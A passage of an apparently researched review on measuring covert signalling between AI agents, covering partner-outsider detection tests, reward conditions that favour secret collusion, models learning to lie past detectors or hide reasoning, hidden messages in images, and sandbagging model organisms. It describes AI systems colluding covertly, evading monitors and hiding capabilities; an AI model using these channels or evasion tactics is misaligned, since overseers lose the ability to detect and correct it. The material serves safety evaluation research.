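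The evaluator does not need to know the code but does need to choose the right task. In another experiment, the same disguised text produced almost no gap when the task was to answer a problem, and a large one when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. The measurement can also miss a signal that affects the partner only later, or one that the partner deliberately ignores during the audit. A gap can also appear even when nothing is hidden, because the outsider is less capable. Anwar and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing several outsiders.

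A gap shows that the partner could benefit from a message, but not that it would use the message in its own work. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether the partner uses it. The method takes a recorded conversation, rewords one message without changing its meaning, and reruns the partner's next decision. If the partner was following a code in the wording, it should now act differently, while an outsider in the same position but without the pair's private instructions and notes should not.

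The size of the change is the total variation distance, which for two possible actions is the difference in how often the reader takes one of them. If a partner lowers its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, the distance is 0.6. If an outsider lowers its price half the time in both cases, its distance is zero. The final measure is the partner's distance minus the outsider's, or 0.6 here.

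Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all copies of one DeepSeek model. When two sellers shared a code, the measure was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.75. It was still about 0.5 when the sender combined the code with a plain statement of what it would do. In the three conditions without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as a monitor, did much worse by reading the messages. From the sender's messages alone, it found collusion in none of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it reported collusion in nine of the ten markets where the researcher had not set up any, apparently because the sellers there talked openly about minimum prices.

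The method can use records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. This could reduce evaluation awareness, although Denamganaï assumes that the models neither know about the method nor adapt to it. The method does not detect a code that still works after rewording, or sellers that collude because they share a financial interest, without sending signals.

So far, these experiments have tested ways of measuring covert signalling, not the models' own tendencies. Anwar and colleagues trained their models to disguise information or disguised it themselves. Denamganaï put the code in the partner's instructions and used a script to write the sender's messages. Neither result shows how often two models would start signalling without being asked.

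Signals between copies of the same model are especially difficult to evaluate. In the two-word game, a sender and receiver succeeded without a code from the researchers, probably because they shared associations. If the outsider were another copy, it would share those associations too and might benefit from the message as much as the receiver did. Anwar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to write loan application summaries whose tone affected a later decision. The original model, before this training, could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. By their definition this is not steganography, but a person reading the summaries might still miss the signal. They suggest that an evaluator concerned about human oversight could use people as the outsiders, or models that approximate human understanding.

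Rare signals are even harder to count. Denamganaï's figures are averages over 40 decisions in each condition, and each decision in the later experiments took 46 model replies, so checking 3,000 messages this way would take 138,000 replies. If one message in a thousand carried a code with an effect of 0.6, the average would rise by only 0.0006, far less than the margin of error in these experiments. The method is therefore much better at detecting a pair of models that signal habitually than at confirming that q is very small.

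## The case for judging safety by what training rewards

Measurements of how often two models signal to each other describe the current versions of those models. Developers keep training their models, and further training can make signalling much more or less common. This is a reason to examine what produces a tendency to signal, especially what training rewards.

The training in question is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If attempts that contain a hidden signal score higher, the model will tend to produce more of them, even if it has no wish to deceive.

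*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an early example from image processing, in which two neural networks learned together to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Training rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructions that matched the original photographs. A map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so the second network should have been unable to restore details such as the black dots on a white roof. It restored them almost perfectly because the first network had hidden the missing information in the map, where people could not see it. The first network was in effect signalling to the second in a way that the check on whether maps looked real did not detect, although neither network had anything like an intention to deceive.

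### The incentive condition

Motwani and colleagues worked out when an objective favours secret collusion between AI agents. They split an agent's objective J into a main goal g, such as raising the value of an investment portfolio, and conditions h on how the agent reaches it, such as not committing fraud:

J = g + h

They then make two assumptions. Collusion helps with the main goal, and helps equally whether it is open or secret:

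g(secret) = g(open) > g(honest)

The agent loses points only for collusion that the overseer sees:

h(secret) = h(honest) > h(open)

Secret collusion therefore beats honest work on g and equals it on h. It equals open collusion on g and beats it on h. Its total is the highest of the three, as in this example:

| | Main goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Open collusion | 8 | −10 | −2 |
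| Secret collusion | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion. That requires the further assumption that the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding. With a penalty of 2, open collusion would score 6 and beat honest work, but secret collusion would still score highest.

The penalty in this example was presumably meant to stop collusion. It makes open collusion a bad choice, but agents that can hide their collusion still gain from it. Motwani and colleagues stress that this can happen simply because a developer specified the objective badly, and that objectives for complex tasks are hard to specify well. Human feedback may not fix the problem, since people can only mark down what they notice.

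### When the overseer catches some of it

The example assumes that the overseer never detects secret collusion. Suppose instead that it does so with probability p, and that the penalty is the same as for open collusion. Secret collusion then scores, on average,

(1 − p) × 8 + p × (8 − 10) = 8 − 10p

Honest work scores higher when 5 > 8 − 10p, or when p is above 0.3. In general, p must exceed the gain from colluding divided by the penalty. A penalty of 30 would lower the threshold to 0.1. With a penalty of 3 or less, honest work would never score higher, even if the overseer caught every case.

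Hidden channels usually carry less information than open ones, as Motwani and colleagues note, so secret collusion may help less than open collusion does. If it raised the main-goal score to only 6 instead of 8, honest work would score higher once p passed 0.1. But the threshold rises if the overseer also penalises some honest work by mistake. If it does so with probability f, honest work scores 5 − 10f, and p has to exceed f by more than 0.3. With an overseer that flagged 35% of secret messages and 10% of honest ones, collusion would still score higher.

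More seriously, p can change during training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used very similar rewards in an experiment on lying to a user rather than signalling to another model. An uncaught lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1 and a caught lie −1. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average, so telling the truth should earn more once t is above one third.

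In one set of runs, the model wrote several answers to each question and learned from how they scored. It ended up lying in the great majority of its answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data. The comparison with one third is rough, because the scores came from a second model trained to imitate the preferences those points produced. But a higher threshold also makes sense because the detector's 70% was measured on a fixed set of examples, and the trained models told lies that it almost always missed. A developer who uses a monitor's detection rate from before training in the formula may therefore be far too optimistic.

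Cundy and Gleave also show how much a model's tendencies depend on its training. They began two runs from the same openly available chat model, which its developer had already trained to be honest. The run with a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers, while the run with a detector that caught 57% produced one that lied in 93%. When the model learned from fixed pairs of answers rather than its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model also kept the rate of lying low, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Testing the original model would not have revealed which of these models it would become.

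### Evidence from language models

The main experiment on how training can produce hidden signalling is *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025). They used gradient-based reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights in response to its scores, and in-context reinforcement learning, which gives feedback in the model's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. They report the first demonstration that mis-specified training rewards can unintentionally lead to steganographic collusion between language models. Neither having an overseer read the messages nor rewording them before they reached the receiver fully prevented it.

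If feedback in a prompt can bring out signalling, a model's tendency to signal could shift during use, without a new training run. However, Mathew and colleagues designed both methods to produce steganography reliably. Their success shows that a bad reward can lead to hidden signalling, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary reward would.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found something similar within a single model. They rewarded small models for correct answers and penalized them for using certain words that they would normally need in their written reasoning. No prompt suggested hiding anything. The models learned to reason their way to the answer without the forbidden words. In a coin-flip tracking task, a trained model was right 98% of the time. When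 the researchers tampered with its disguised reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, so the model was evidently relying on what it had written.

In another task, the models answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost points for using certain characters' names. They also began to disguise names that training had never penalised. A developer could not have predicted the full extent of this behaviour from a list of the penalties.

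Schulz and colleagues dispute how much these results show. They do not count what Skaf and colleagues found as steganographic reasoning, because the models only avoided particular words and did not disguise their reasoning as text about something else. They accept that Mathew and colleagues showed models learning to pass hidden messages under conditions that resemble real training, but argue that this is weak evidence that models will learn to hide a whole chain of reasoning, which was much harder in their own experiments.

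In the same experiments, a model trained on rewards quickly learned to pass hidden messages, even when it had to devise the scheme itself. This result differs from the one in *Hidden in Plain Text* because training directly rewarded the model for getting the information across and lowered the reward when a monitor found the text suspicious.

Another of their runs comes closer to showing how hiding could arise as a by-product. It used the packing puzzle that makes hiding information unusually convenient, and rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem. The prompt described a way of recording intermediate steps, but the model earned nothing for using it. A smaller model never did better than chance. By the thirtieth training step, a much larger one was using the scheme perfectly and getting every final answer right. The same reward can therefore have no effect on one model and a large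 effect on a more capable one, so a developer cannot assume that a reward that was harmless for an earlier model will be harmless for a newer one.

### Small games and real training

One objection is that these researchers built small games that reward signalling. Skaf and colleagues used a list of forbidden words as their monitor, which is much cruder than a model that assesses meaning. They introduced the penalties in stages, after the model had learned the task, because this seemed to make disguised solutions easier to find. Even so, only one of three coin-flip runs succeeded within six hours. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so it is little evidence of how often the behaviour would arise even in that game.

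The reply is that such experiments show the mechanism is possible but don't measure how common it is. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from them. To forecast how often the mechanism will occur, a developer would need to know how often real training meets the incentive condition and how often models then find a way to exploit it.

Small experiments can also understate the risk. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains a hidden signal that helps another model. A run of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including one, whereas a run of 100,000 will include ten on average. Commercial training runs are far larger than academic ones, so they give models many more chances to produce a working signal by chance.

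Some evidence suggests that real training can involve this kind of pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the models that score attempts during training could read the chain of thought in some training of recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scoring model handled 1.5% of attempts. The same happened in about 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second such incident at Anthropic. If a scoring model marks an attempt down for what the reasoning reveals, training penalises a visible sign of a behaviour and not necessarily the behaviour itself.

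OpenAI looked for damage and found no large effect. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning exposed the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but points out that the tests could have missed a subtle effect. For example, a model that occasionally wrote about having harmful goals might have learned to stop mentioning them, with no other change in its reasoning. Redwood puts the chance of this at roughly 3%. It also notes that even a small fraction of the full training run may exceed the amount of training in almost all published research on the question.

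These incidents involved models' private reasoning, not messages between models, and nobody has shown that they led to hidden signals. They show that a developer can apply training pressure it meant to avoid. Schulz and colleagues say researchers have not yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and offer three possible explanations. Current training may put little direct pressure on the reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be too hard to learn. If the first explanation is the main one, the continued absence of steganographic reasoning depends on developers continuing to put little direct pressure on the reasoning.

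### Judging a model by its rewards

A developer who took this approach would check whether each training run meets both parts of the incentive condition. The first is that agents score better when they share information that the rules tell them to keep apart. The second is that sharing it lowers their score only when someone notices. If a run meets both, a clean record in earlier tests offers little reassurance about the model it produces.

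It can be hard to find out what training rewarded. OpenAI discovered its accidental scoring only after building a system to detect it and searching through past training. People outside the company have even less information, since the scale of such training is commercially sensitive. Examining only the latest run may not be enough either. Redwood notes that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on habits that the older models acquired under different rewards.

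The rewards also don't fully determine how a model will behave. A model may never find the highest-scoring behaviour, as happened with the smaller model in the packing puzzle, or its training may keep it close to an honest starting point. A model can also learn to hide things that no reward directly targeted. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model only on whether its final output looks safe can make its reasoning look safe too, while bad behaviour continues. One reason is that a habit learned for outputs can spread to the reasoning. Examining the rewards could therefore miss a problem as well as raise a false alarm.

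The approach is more useful for deciding what to change. Chu and colleagues suggested giving their networks an extra channel for the information that maps leave out, so there would be less need to hide it. Similarly, a developer could let agents openly share whatever they legitimately need for their work, which would reduce the gain from secret coordination. This would not help where the forbidden information itself raises the score, as inside information does in a trading task. The developer would then have to change the main goal or make detection more likely.

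Motwani and colleagues think that a monitor can in principle deter agents that know it will penalise hidden messages. They doubt that training can remove the behaviour, because if two agents share a large body of knowledge, or one whose extent the developer does not know, there may be too many possible signals to suppress. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one monitor out of training. The model cannot adapt to that monitor's mistakes during training, so if the monitor suddenly disagreed with those used in training, this would be a sign that the model had learned to evade the training monitors.

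## Whether prompting finds a model's full signalling ability or fine-tuning is needed

A developer needs to know how well its existing model can signal covertly, and evaluators have two main ways to find out. They can prompt the model to signal, revising the prompt until the score stops rising, or they can fine-tune the model on the task and then test it. Prompting may underestimate the model's ability if the prompts are poor, while fine-tuning may overestimate it by teaching the model to signal better than it could before.

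### What each method can miss

A prompt has to explain what the sender should hide, from whom, and what information the receiver will have. A model that misinterprets any of this can fail at a task it is able to do. Evaluators therefore try many prompts and keep the best, but the best score tends to overstate how often the model succeeds with that prompt. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with each of 20 prompts. If the evaluator tests every prompt on 50 messages, the best of the 20 will typically score about 63% by luck alone. Testing the chosen prompt again on new messages corrects this error, but it doesn't show whether an untried prompt would have done much better.

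Prompting also works only if the model cooperates. A model may refuse, as Claude models often did in tests by Schulz and colleagues, or it may underperform on purpose. In both cases the score reflects what the model was willing to do.

Fine-tuning removes some of these limits. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects examples of correct answers and adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. The wording of the request matters less because the examples show exactly what the task is, and a model trained on thousands of compliant answers will rarely refuse.

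Fine-tuning a model on examples of covert signalling may teach it something it could not do before. Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons such as too little data or a faulty training run, so a low score afterwards does not prove that the model is unable to signal. Outside researchers often cannot fine-tune the most advanced models freely because the developers do not release the weights, so much of the evidence on those models comes from prompting alone.

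### Prompted tests of GPT-4 and its predecessors

Motwani and colleagues published an early and unusually broad set of prompted tests in 2024. They first listed the skills that different kinds of steganography require. The simplest kind, which alters an existing text, requires none of the five specialist skills on their list. The most secure kind requires four, including a model's ability to work out the probabilities of its own next words. A model that fails the specialist tests may therefore still manage simple steganography.

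The researchers asked models to explain their reasoning before or after answering, and used published techniques to deal with refusals. GPT-4 could encode and decode text correctly 92% of the time with one standard code, but only 54% with another that most people would find easier. Two copies of GPT-4, each asked to write a program for encoding and decoding, settled on the same one about 22% of the time. GPT-4 could sometimes write out its own word probabilities for whole sentences, but only in very simple settings.

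Evaluators who tried only the code that people find easier would have seen 54% instead of 92% and judged GPT-4 much less capable. Choosing tests by what seems easy to the evaluator can therefore lead to underestimating a model.

Motwani and colleagues also ran some of the tests on five other models, the oldest of which was GPT-2. Larger models generally did better, sometimes with sudden jumps, and the scores for agreeing on a code and for using standard codes closely followed the models' results on general benchmarks. Signalling ability may grow with general ability, or better models may be better at following complicated test instructions. Prompted scores alone cannot separate these explanations. GPT-2, for example, had no training in following instructions, so its failure to encode a message when asked is weak evidence of what it could have learned to encode.

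### Finding the step that fails

Another group of researchers tried to find out why models from 2025 fail at signalling. They split the task into steps, from settling on a method to recovering the secret, and tested each one.

In the first test, the sending and receiving models shared a key and could choose any signalling method, but had no tools for running code. OpenAI's o3-mini was particularly good at writing the messages. Models from DeepSeek and Google read them as well as another copy of o3-mini did, so having the same weights as the sender gave no advantage.

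The result changed when the sender also had to choose the key. GPT-4.1 could still read about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse. A copy of the sender has a better chance of guessing the key, but only when the sender is free to choose it.

The researchers then had o3-mini hide a short message in harmless text of its own choosing, and traced each failure to a particular step. The two largest obstacles were that the models handled text poorly without tools and could not produce a key that other models would not guess. The researchers also suspected that the models did not properly understand their role in the exchange.

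These obstacles need different remedies. A clearer prompt might fix a misunderstanding, and a tool for running code might fix clumsy handling of text. Neither changes the model, so an evaluator who leaves them out will underestimate what the model can already do. Finding a key that other models cannot guess is a different problem, because the two sides need knowledge that the others lack.

One weak step can also conceal strength in all the others. Suppose that signalling takes four independent steps, and that a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 20% of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 15% of attempts:

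0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15

If a tool raises the weak step to 90%, the model will complete about 66% of tasks. An evaluator who knew only the first figure would have little reason to expect the second.

### Messages hidden in images

In October 2026, Bryan Chan and three colleagues in a Singapore fellowship programme on AI safety reported much stronger results from prompting. According to the French technology site Clubic, they gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short phrases in fifteen languages and told it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking image, without saying how. A fresh session of the same model then received a screenshot of each image, but not the code that had drawn it, and had to decide whether the image contained a message and, if so, recover it.

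The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a reader and as a sender:

| Sender | Reader | Messages recovered | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65–87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76–94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71–92% |

Guessing would almost never recover a whole sentence, so these scores are good evidence of ability. They also show that prompting can reveal a great deal of ability even when the evaluator neither fine-tunes the model nor supplies a method.

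The table also helps separate the sender's failures from the reader's. Astra recovered 44 of Fable's messages, so at least 44 of the images held a readable message. Fable missed at least five of those. An evaluator who had tested Fable only with a copy of itself would have measured a 78% success rate and might have blamed the sender for all 11 failures, even though at least 88% of Fable's messages were readable.

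This does not establish that Astra is the better reader. Both models were tested on the same 50 images, so the comparison depends on the images that only one of them could read. In the case most favourable to Astra, it read every image that Fable read and five more. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The two senders preferred different methods when given the same instruction. According to Clubic, some of Fable's methods generally survived the screenshot, while others mostly did not. A prompt that leaves the method open therefore tests the model's choice of method as well as its skill in using it. Telling Fable that the reader would see only a screenshot, or asking it to check its work as a screenshot, might have raised the score.

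The wording of the reader's prompt also mattered, since how well a model appears to read messages can depend heavily on the prompt. The study's prompt told the reader to assume nothing but raised the possibility of a message. Outside the study, someone had to ask Fable and Astra very leading questions before they noticed the phrase in one of the images, according to Clubic, which cites Gizmodo.

The study is weaker evidence about concealment. The researchers had difficulty spotting the messages, but that does not replace a controlled test of detection. They also said that the decoding is obvious to anyone watching the model's tool calls (its requests to run other programs), because the receiving model wrote code to measure what was in the picture. An observer who sees only the images is much less able to detect the signalling. Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل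 الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026) also reports the researchers' caution that they explicitly asked the models to hide messages or look for them.

Fable and Astra did far better than the 2025 models in the step-by-step study, but the comparison cannot show why, because they are newer, hid messages in pictures instead of text, and had a reader that could run code. Fable's 88% as a sender is also not an upper limit, because the researchers tried neither fine-tuning nor an easier version of the task in which the reader gets the image's source code. They left out the easier version because models decode it without difficulty.

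### Teaching models published schemes

*StegoBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It is a benchmark of 18 schemes from existing research for hiding information in text, and it tests which of them a language model can learn through supervised fine-tuning. The schemes fall into four families, which work through word choice, grammar, text structure, or the probabilities with which a model generates its words.

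Fine-tuning succeeded when a scheme required only separate, local choices as the model wrote. The best evidence comes from two word-choice schemes, Chang & Clark and Shirali. Schemes that required control over the structure of a whole text, or over the statistical distribution of its words, were far less reliable. Several schemes that generate text from scratch collapsed during training.

The benchmark reports success as a bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that come out wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Chang & Clark reached between 0.007 and 0.032, and Shirali between 0.002 and 0.017. These rates all look tiny, but a message contains many bits, and a single error may spoil it. If b is the bit error rate and errors are independent, the chance that a message of n bits arrives intact is

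(1 − b)ⁿ

At eight bits per character, 32 bits is four characters of text and 128 bits is sixteen:

| Scheme and end of its range | Bit error rate | 32 bits intact | 128 bits intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirali, lowest | 0.002 | 94% | 77% |
| Chang & Clark, lowest | 0.007 | 80% | 41% |
| Shirali, highest | 0.017 | 58% | 11% |
| Chang & Clark, highest | 0.032 | 35% | 2% |

A short message therefore usually arrives intact at 0.007 but usually does not at 0.032. This matters a great deal for a password, because one wrong character makes it useless.

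However, errors may not be independent. A model might write most messages perfectly and garble a few. If half the bits in a garbled message are wrong, an overall error rate of 0.032 means that 6.4% of messages are garbled and 93.6% are intact. The bit error rate alone is therefore compatible with either 35% or 94% of messages being intact, so an evaluator who wants to know how often whole messages are intact should count them directly.

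A message with errors can still convey a lot. If the hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the mutual information for each bit is

1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂ (1 − b)

Each transmitted bit conveys about 0.94 bits of information at an error rate of 0.007 and 0.80 bits at 0.032. Even at the higher rate, a 32-bit message conveys about 25 bits. This easily meets the first half of the formal condition for a working channel, although the message arrives intact only about a third of the time.

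None of these figures measures secrecy, because a model can reproduce a scheme accurately in prose that an observer would find odd. *StegoBench* treats detectability as a separate question.

### Why size mattered little

Small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the schemes that fine-tuning could teach, whereas ability rose with size in the tests by Motwani and colleagues. Prompting may explain the difference. A prompted model has to understand the request, and in many tests it also has to think of a method that its partner will think of too. Larger models are likely to be better at both. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples supply the method, and the model only has to reproduce it.

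The kind of scheme probably matters as well. A small model can choose a suitable word for a sentence, and a scheme built from such choices requires little planning. Once the error rate is below 1%, a larger model can also barely improve on it.

The result should not be extended to harder tasks such as steganographic reasoning, where Schulz and colleagues found that general capability did matter. An evaluator might reasonably use a small model to estimate how well a large one could learn a simple word-choice scheme, but the same method could badly underestimate how well the large model would learn to hide a chain of reasoning.

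The failures in *StegoBench* do not prove that models cannot use the schemes involved, because a training run may collapse due to problems with the data or the training settings. A model might also be bad at every published scheme in some family but good at a method of its own. Fable and Astra, for example, were good at their own methods when nobody gave them one. Fine-tuning on a fixed list of schemes cannot reveal a model's ability to use schemes outside the list.

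### Revealing an ability and teaching one

Suppose that a model recovers 20% of hidden messages with the best prompt anyone has found, and 90% after fine-tuning. The gain has two possible sources. Fine-tuning may have revealed an ability that the prompts failed to bring out, or it may have taught the model a new one. Write P for the prompted score, F for the fine-tuned score, R for the part of the gain that was revealed and T for the part that was taught:

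F − P = R + T

The test measures the model's score with prompting (20%) and after fine-tuning (90%), but it doesn't show how much of the gain is ability the model already had and how much is ability that fine-tuning taught it. The original model's ability was 90% if fine-tuning only revealed existing ability, and 20% if the whole gain was taught. Whether the fine-tuned score describes the original model therefore depends on this split.

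An evaluator could show that the ability was already there in some form by finding a prompt that gets the original model to 90%, since prompting doesn't change the weights. But a prompt can also give the model new knowledge. Tailor and colleagues explained to Claude Haiku 4.5 how to extract the secret, which it may not have been able to work out for itself, so the fair conclusion is that the model could do the task once it had the explanation. Evaluators should therefore report what the prompt contained along with the score.

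If no such prompt turns up, the evaluator has to look for indirect evidence.

**The number of examples.** A few examples can show a model what the evaluator wants, but they cannot contain much of a complicated skill. Take a scheme that relies on an arbitrary table of 1,000 entries, each standing for a 0 or a 1. Ten training examples that use 20 entries each can cover at most 200 of them. A model that learned the table only from these examples would have to guess at the other 800. If messages use all the entries equally often, its error rate would be at least

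0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If the model's error rate was 0.05 instead, it must have already learned most of the table. This is possible with a published scheme, since the model's pretraining data may have included a description of it.

After 10,000 examples, the same error rate would not be evidence that the model already knew the table, because the examples would have covered it many times. The argument is also weak for a scheme with a simple rule, which a capable model could learn from a handful of examples. Evaluators should test the model after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples as well as at the end. An early jump in accuracy suggests that fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had, although a model that learns quickly can also improve this early. A slow climb suggests that fine-tuning taught the ability.

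How to interpret the amount of training a model needs depends on the type of training. Training with rewards can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Schulz and colleagues used about a hundred steps of it to teach a fairly small model to hide information, so the model could probably already do part of the task. A hundred steps can include thousands of attempts, though, so the model may have succeeded only very rarely before training. The evaluator can check by having the original model try the task several thousand times and counting its successes.

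If an evaluator trains and tests a model on the same signalling scheme, the training could have taught the model everything the test requires, even if the test uses new secrets to rule out memorised answers. A better design trains the model on some schemes and tests it on a different one, described only in the prompt. The training can then make the model cooperative and familiar with the format without showing it the scheme in the test.

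The schemes in *StegoBench* would suit such an experiment. An evaluator could train a model on 17 of them and test it on the eighteenth, or leave out an entire family. Leaving out a family is more demanding, because two word-choice schemes may be so similar that learning one means learning most of the other. If a model trained only on word-choice schemes then did well on a grammatical one, it would be very unlikely that the training examples had given it that specific skill, though they could still have given it some general skill at hiding information.

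A negative result would be less informative, because training on unrelated tasks may fail to bring out an ability that training on the right task would reveal.

Fine-tuning can add one part of signalling while the rest comes from the original model. In the step-by-step study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary phrases that contained no hidden messages. The phrases made it favour a particular key, a preference other models did not share, and afterwards no other model could read what it wrote. The phrases could not have taught it to encode or decode, so it must already have had those skills. Its success rate after fine-tuning would be fair evidence of the original model's skill with a code, but not of its ability to find a private key unaided.

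An evaluator can also give the same training to a control model that is known to lack the ability. Suppose the tested model rises to 90% after training. If the control stays at 20%, the training examples were not enough by themselves to produce the higher score. The tested model may already have had the ability, or it may only have learned faster. If the control also reaches 90%, the examples were enough to teach the skill from nothing, so the tested model's 90% is not evidence for or against its having had the ability before training. The evaluator then has only the prompted score and the other comparisons to go on.

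A suitable control is hard to find because it should resemble the tested model in everything except the ability to signal, and a smaller or older model differs in many other ways. Motwani and colleagues suggest two safety measures that could also produce a control: removing material about steganography from a model's training data, and making a trained model unlearn it. They warn that thorough filtering is difficult and may reduce performance, and that models may work out things not in their data. A filtered model might therefore still have some ability to signal.

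The small models in *StegoBench* serve as a rough control. If they had less signalling ability than the large models before fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning brought both to similar error rates, then the training examples probably supplied much of the skill. For the word-choice schemes, a low error rate after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what the original model could do. Prompted scores for every model before fine-tuning would make this conclusion firmer, because the small models may already have been able to make these word choices.

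### When a taught ability matters

A taught ability is still a real ability of the fine-tuned model. Whether it matters for the original model depends largely on who could repeat the training. If customers can download the model's weights or pay to fine-tune it, some could teach it the same scheme with similar examples, so the full 90% is a fair estimate of what they could achieve.

Signalling ability that appears only after fine-tuning is less relevant to a model that stays on the developer's servers with fixed weights. Nobody will give that model thousands of worked examples by accident, so the ability it already has matters more. But a long prompt can contain many examples, and Motwani and colleagues point out that agents may gain steganographic abilities from instructions they receive while running. The number of examples needed helps in judging this risk, since ten would fit easily into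 a prompt and 10,000 long ones might not.

A cautious developer could ignore the distinction and treat the whole fine-tuned score as the model's ability, but the scores may then be too similar to distinguish between models. If both small and large models can learn a word-choice scheme almost perfectly, nearly all of them will be rated as having the same high ability, including those that could not use the scheme at all without training. A developer choosing between two such models would learn more from their prompted scores and from how many examples each one needed to learn the scheme.

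## Whether a model could hide its signalling ability during a test

A model may also score low on a signalling test because it hid its ability. Prompting and fine-tuning are both meant to prevent this, but an evaluator testing a real model has no independent measure of its ability, and so cannot tell whether they worked. Researchers therefore try these methods on model organisms, which are models with a known ability that have been made to hide it, and see which methods bring the ability back.

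*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard designs. In one, researchers prompt the model to underperform and give it a reason to, without changing its weights. In the other, they train the model to answer correctly only when its prompt contains a trigger, such as a password.

Results from the prompted design can mislead. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes training methods that stopped prompted models from sandbagging, but only because they made the models worse at following their standing instructions in general, including the instruction to sandbag. This is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a model that underperforms for some other reason.

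### Password-locked models

The password design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). Under the paper's definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, if a prompt includes a French–English dictionary, a correct translation doesn't show that the model can translate French words. An ability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

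The researchers trained a model to hide an ability. They paired questions containing a password with good answers, and paired similar questions that lacked the password with answers from a much weaker model. The trained model then answered like the weaker one unless the question contained the password. The researchers could measure its true ability by including the password, and then test how much of that ability an evaluator could recover without it.

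Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never learned to underperform were much less effective.

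The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from a model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their true ability, and adding more demonstrations did not fix this. An evaluator who cannot produce excellent demonstrations may therefore still underestimate a model after fine-tuning it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way of grading answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain mistakes in it. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there were few good ones to reward.

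These models learned to hide their abilities in a short round of training at the end, which may have made the hiding easy to undo. In a toy experiment, small models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training could all be unlocked eventually, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations.

### A model that is harder to unlock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model organism whose hidden ability is harder to recover than that of an ordinary password-locked model. The researchers added circuit-breaking, which trains the model so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still recover the hidden ability in both models. On a coding task, only fine-tuning could recover it in the circuit-broken model. Combining methods helped, but the researchers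 recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

A signalling test is more like the coding task, because the sender has to write a whole message. An evaluator should not assume that prompts which stop sandbagging on multiple-choice questions will also work in a signalling test.

The study also tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone. An earlier workshop version had reported that steering worked on multiple-choice questions, but the published version reported that it failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, have since shown that a different kind of steering does work on them. Their method replaces the internal activity h with

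h − (h · v)v + tv

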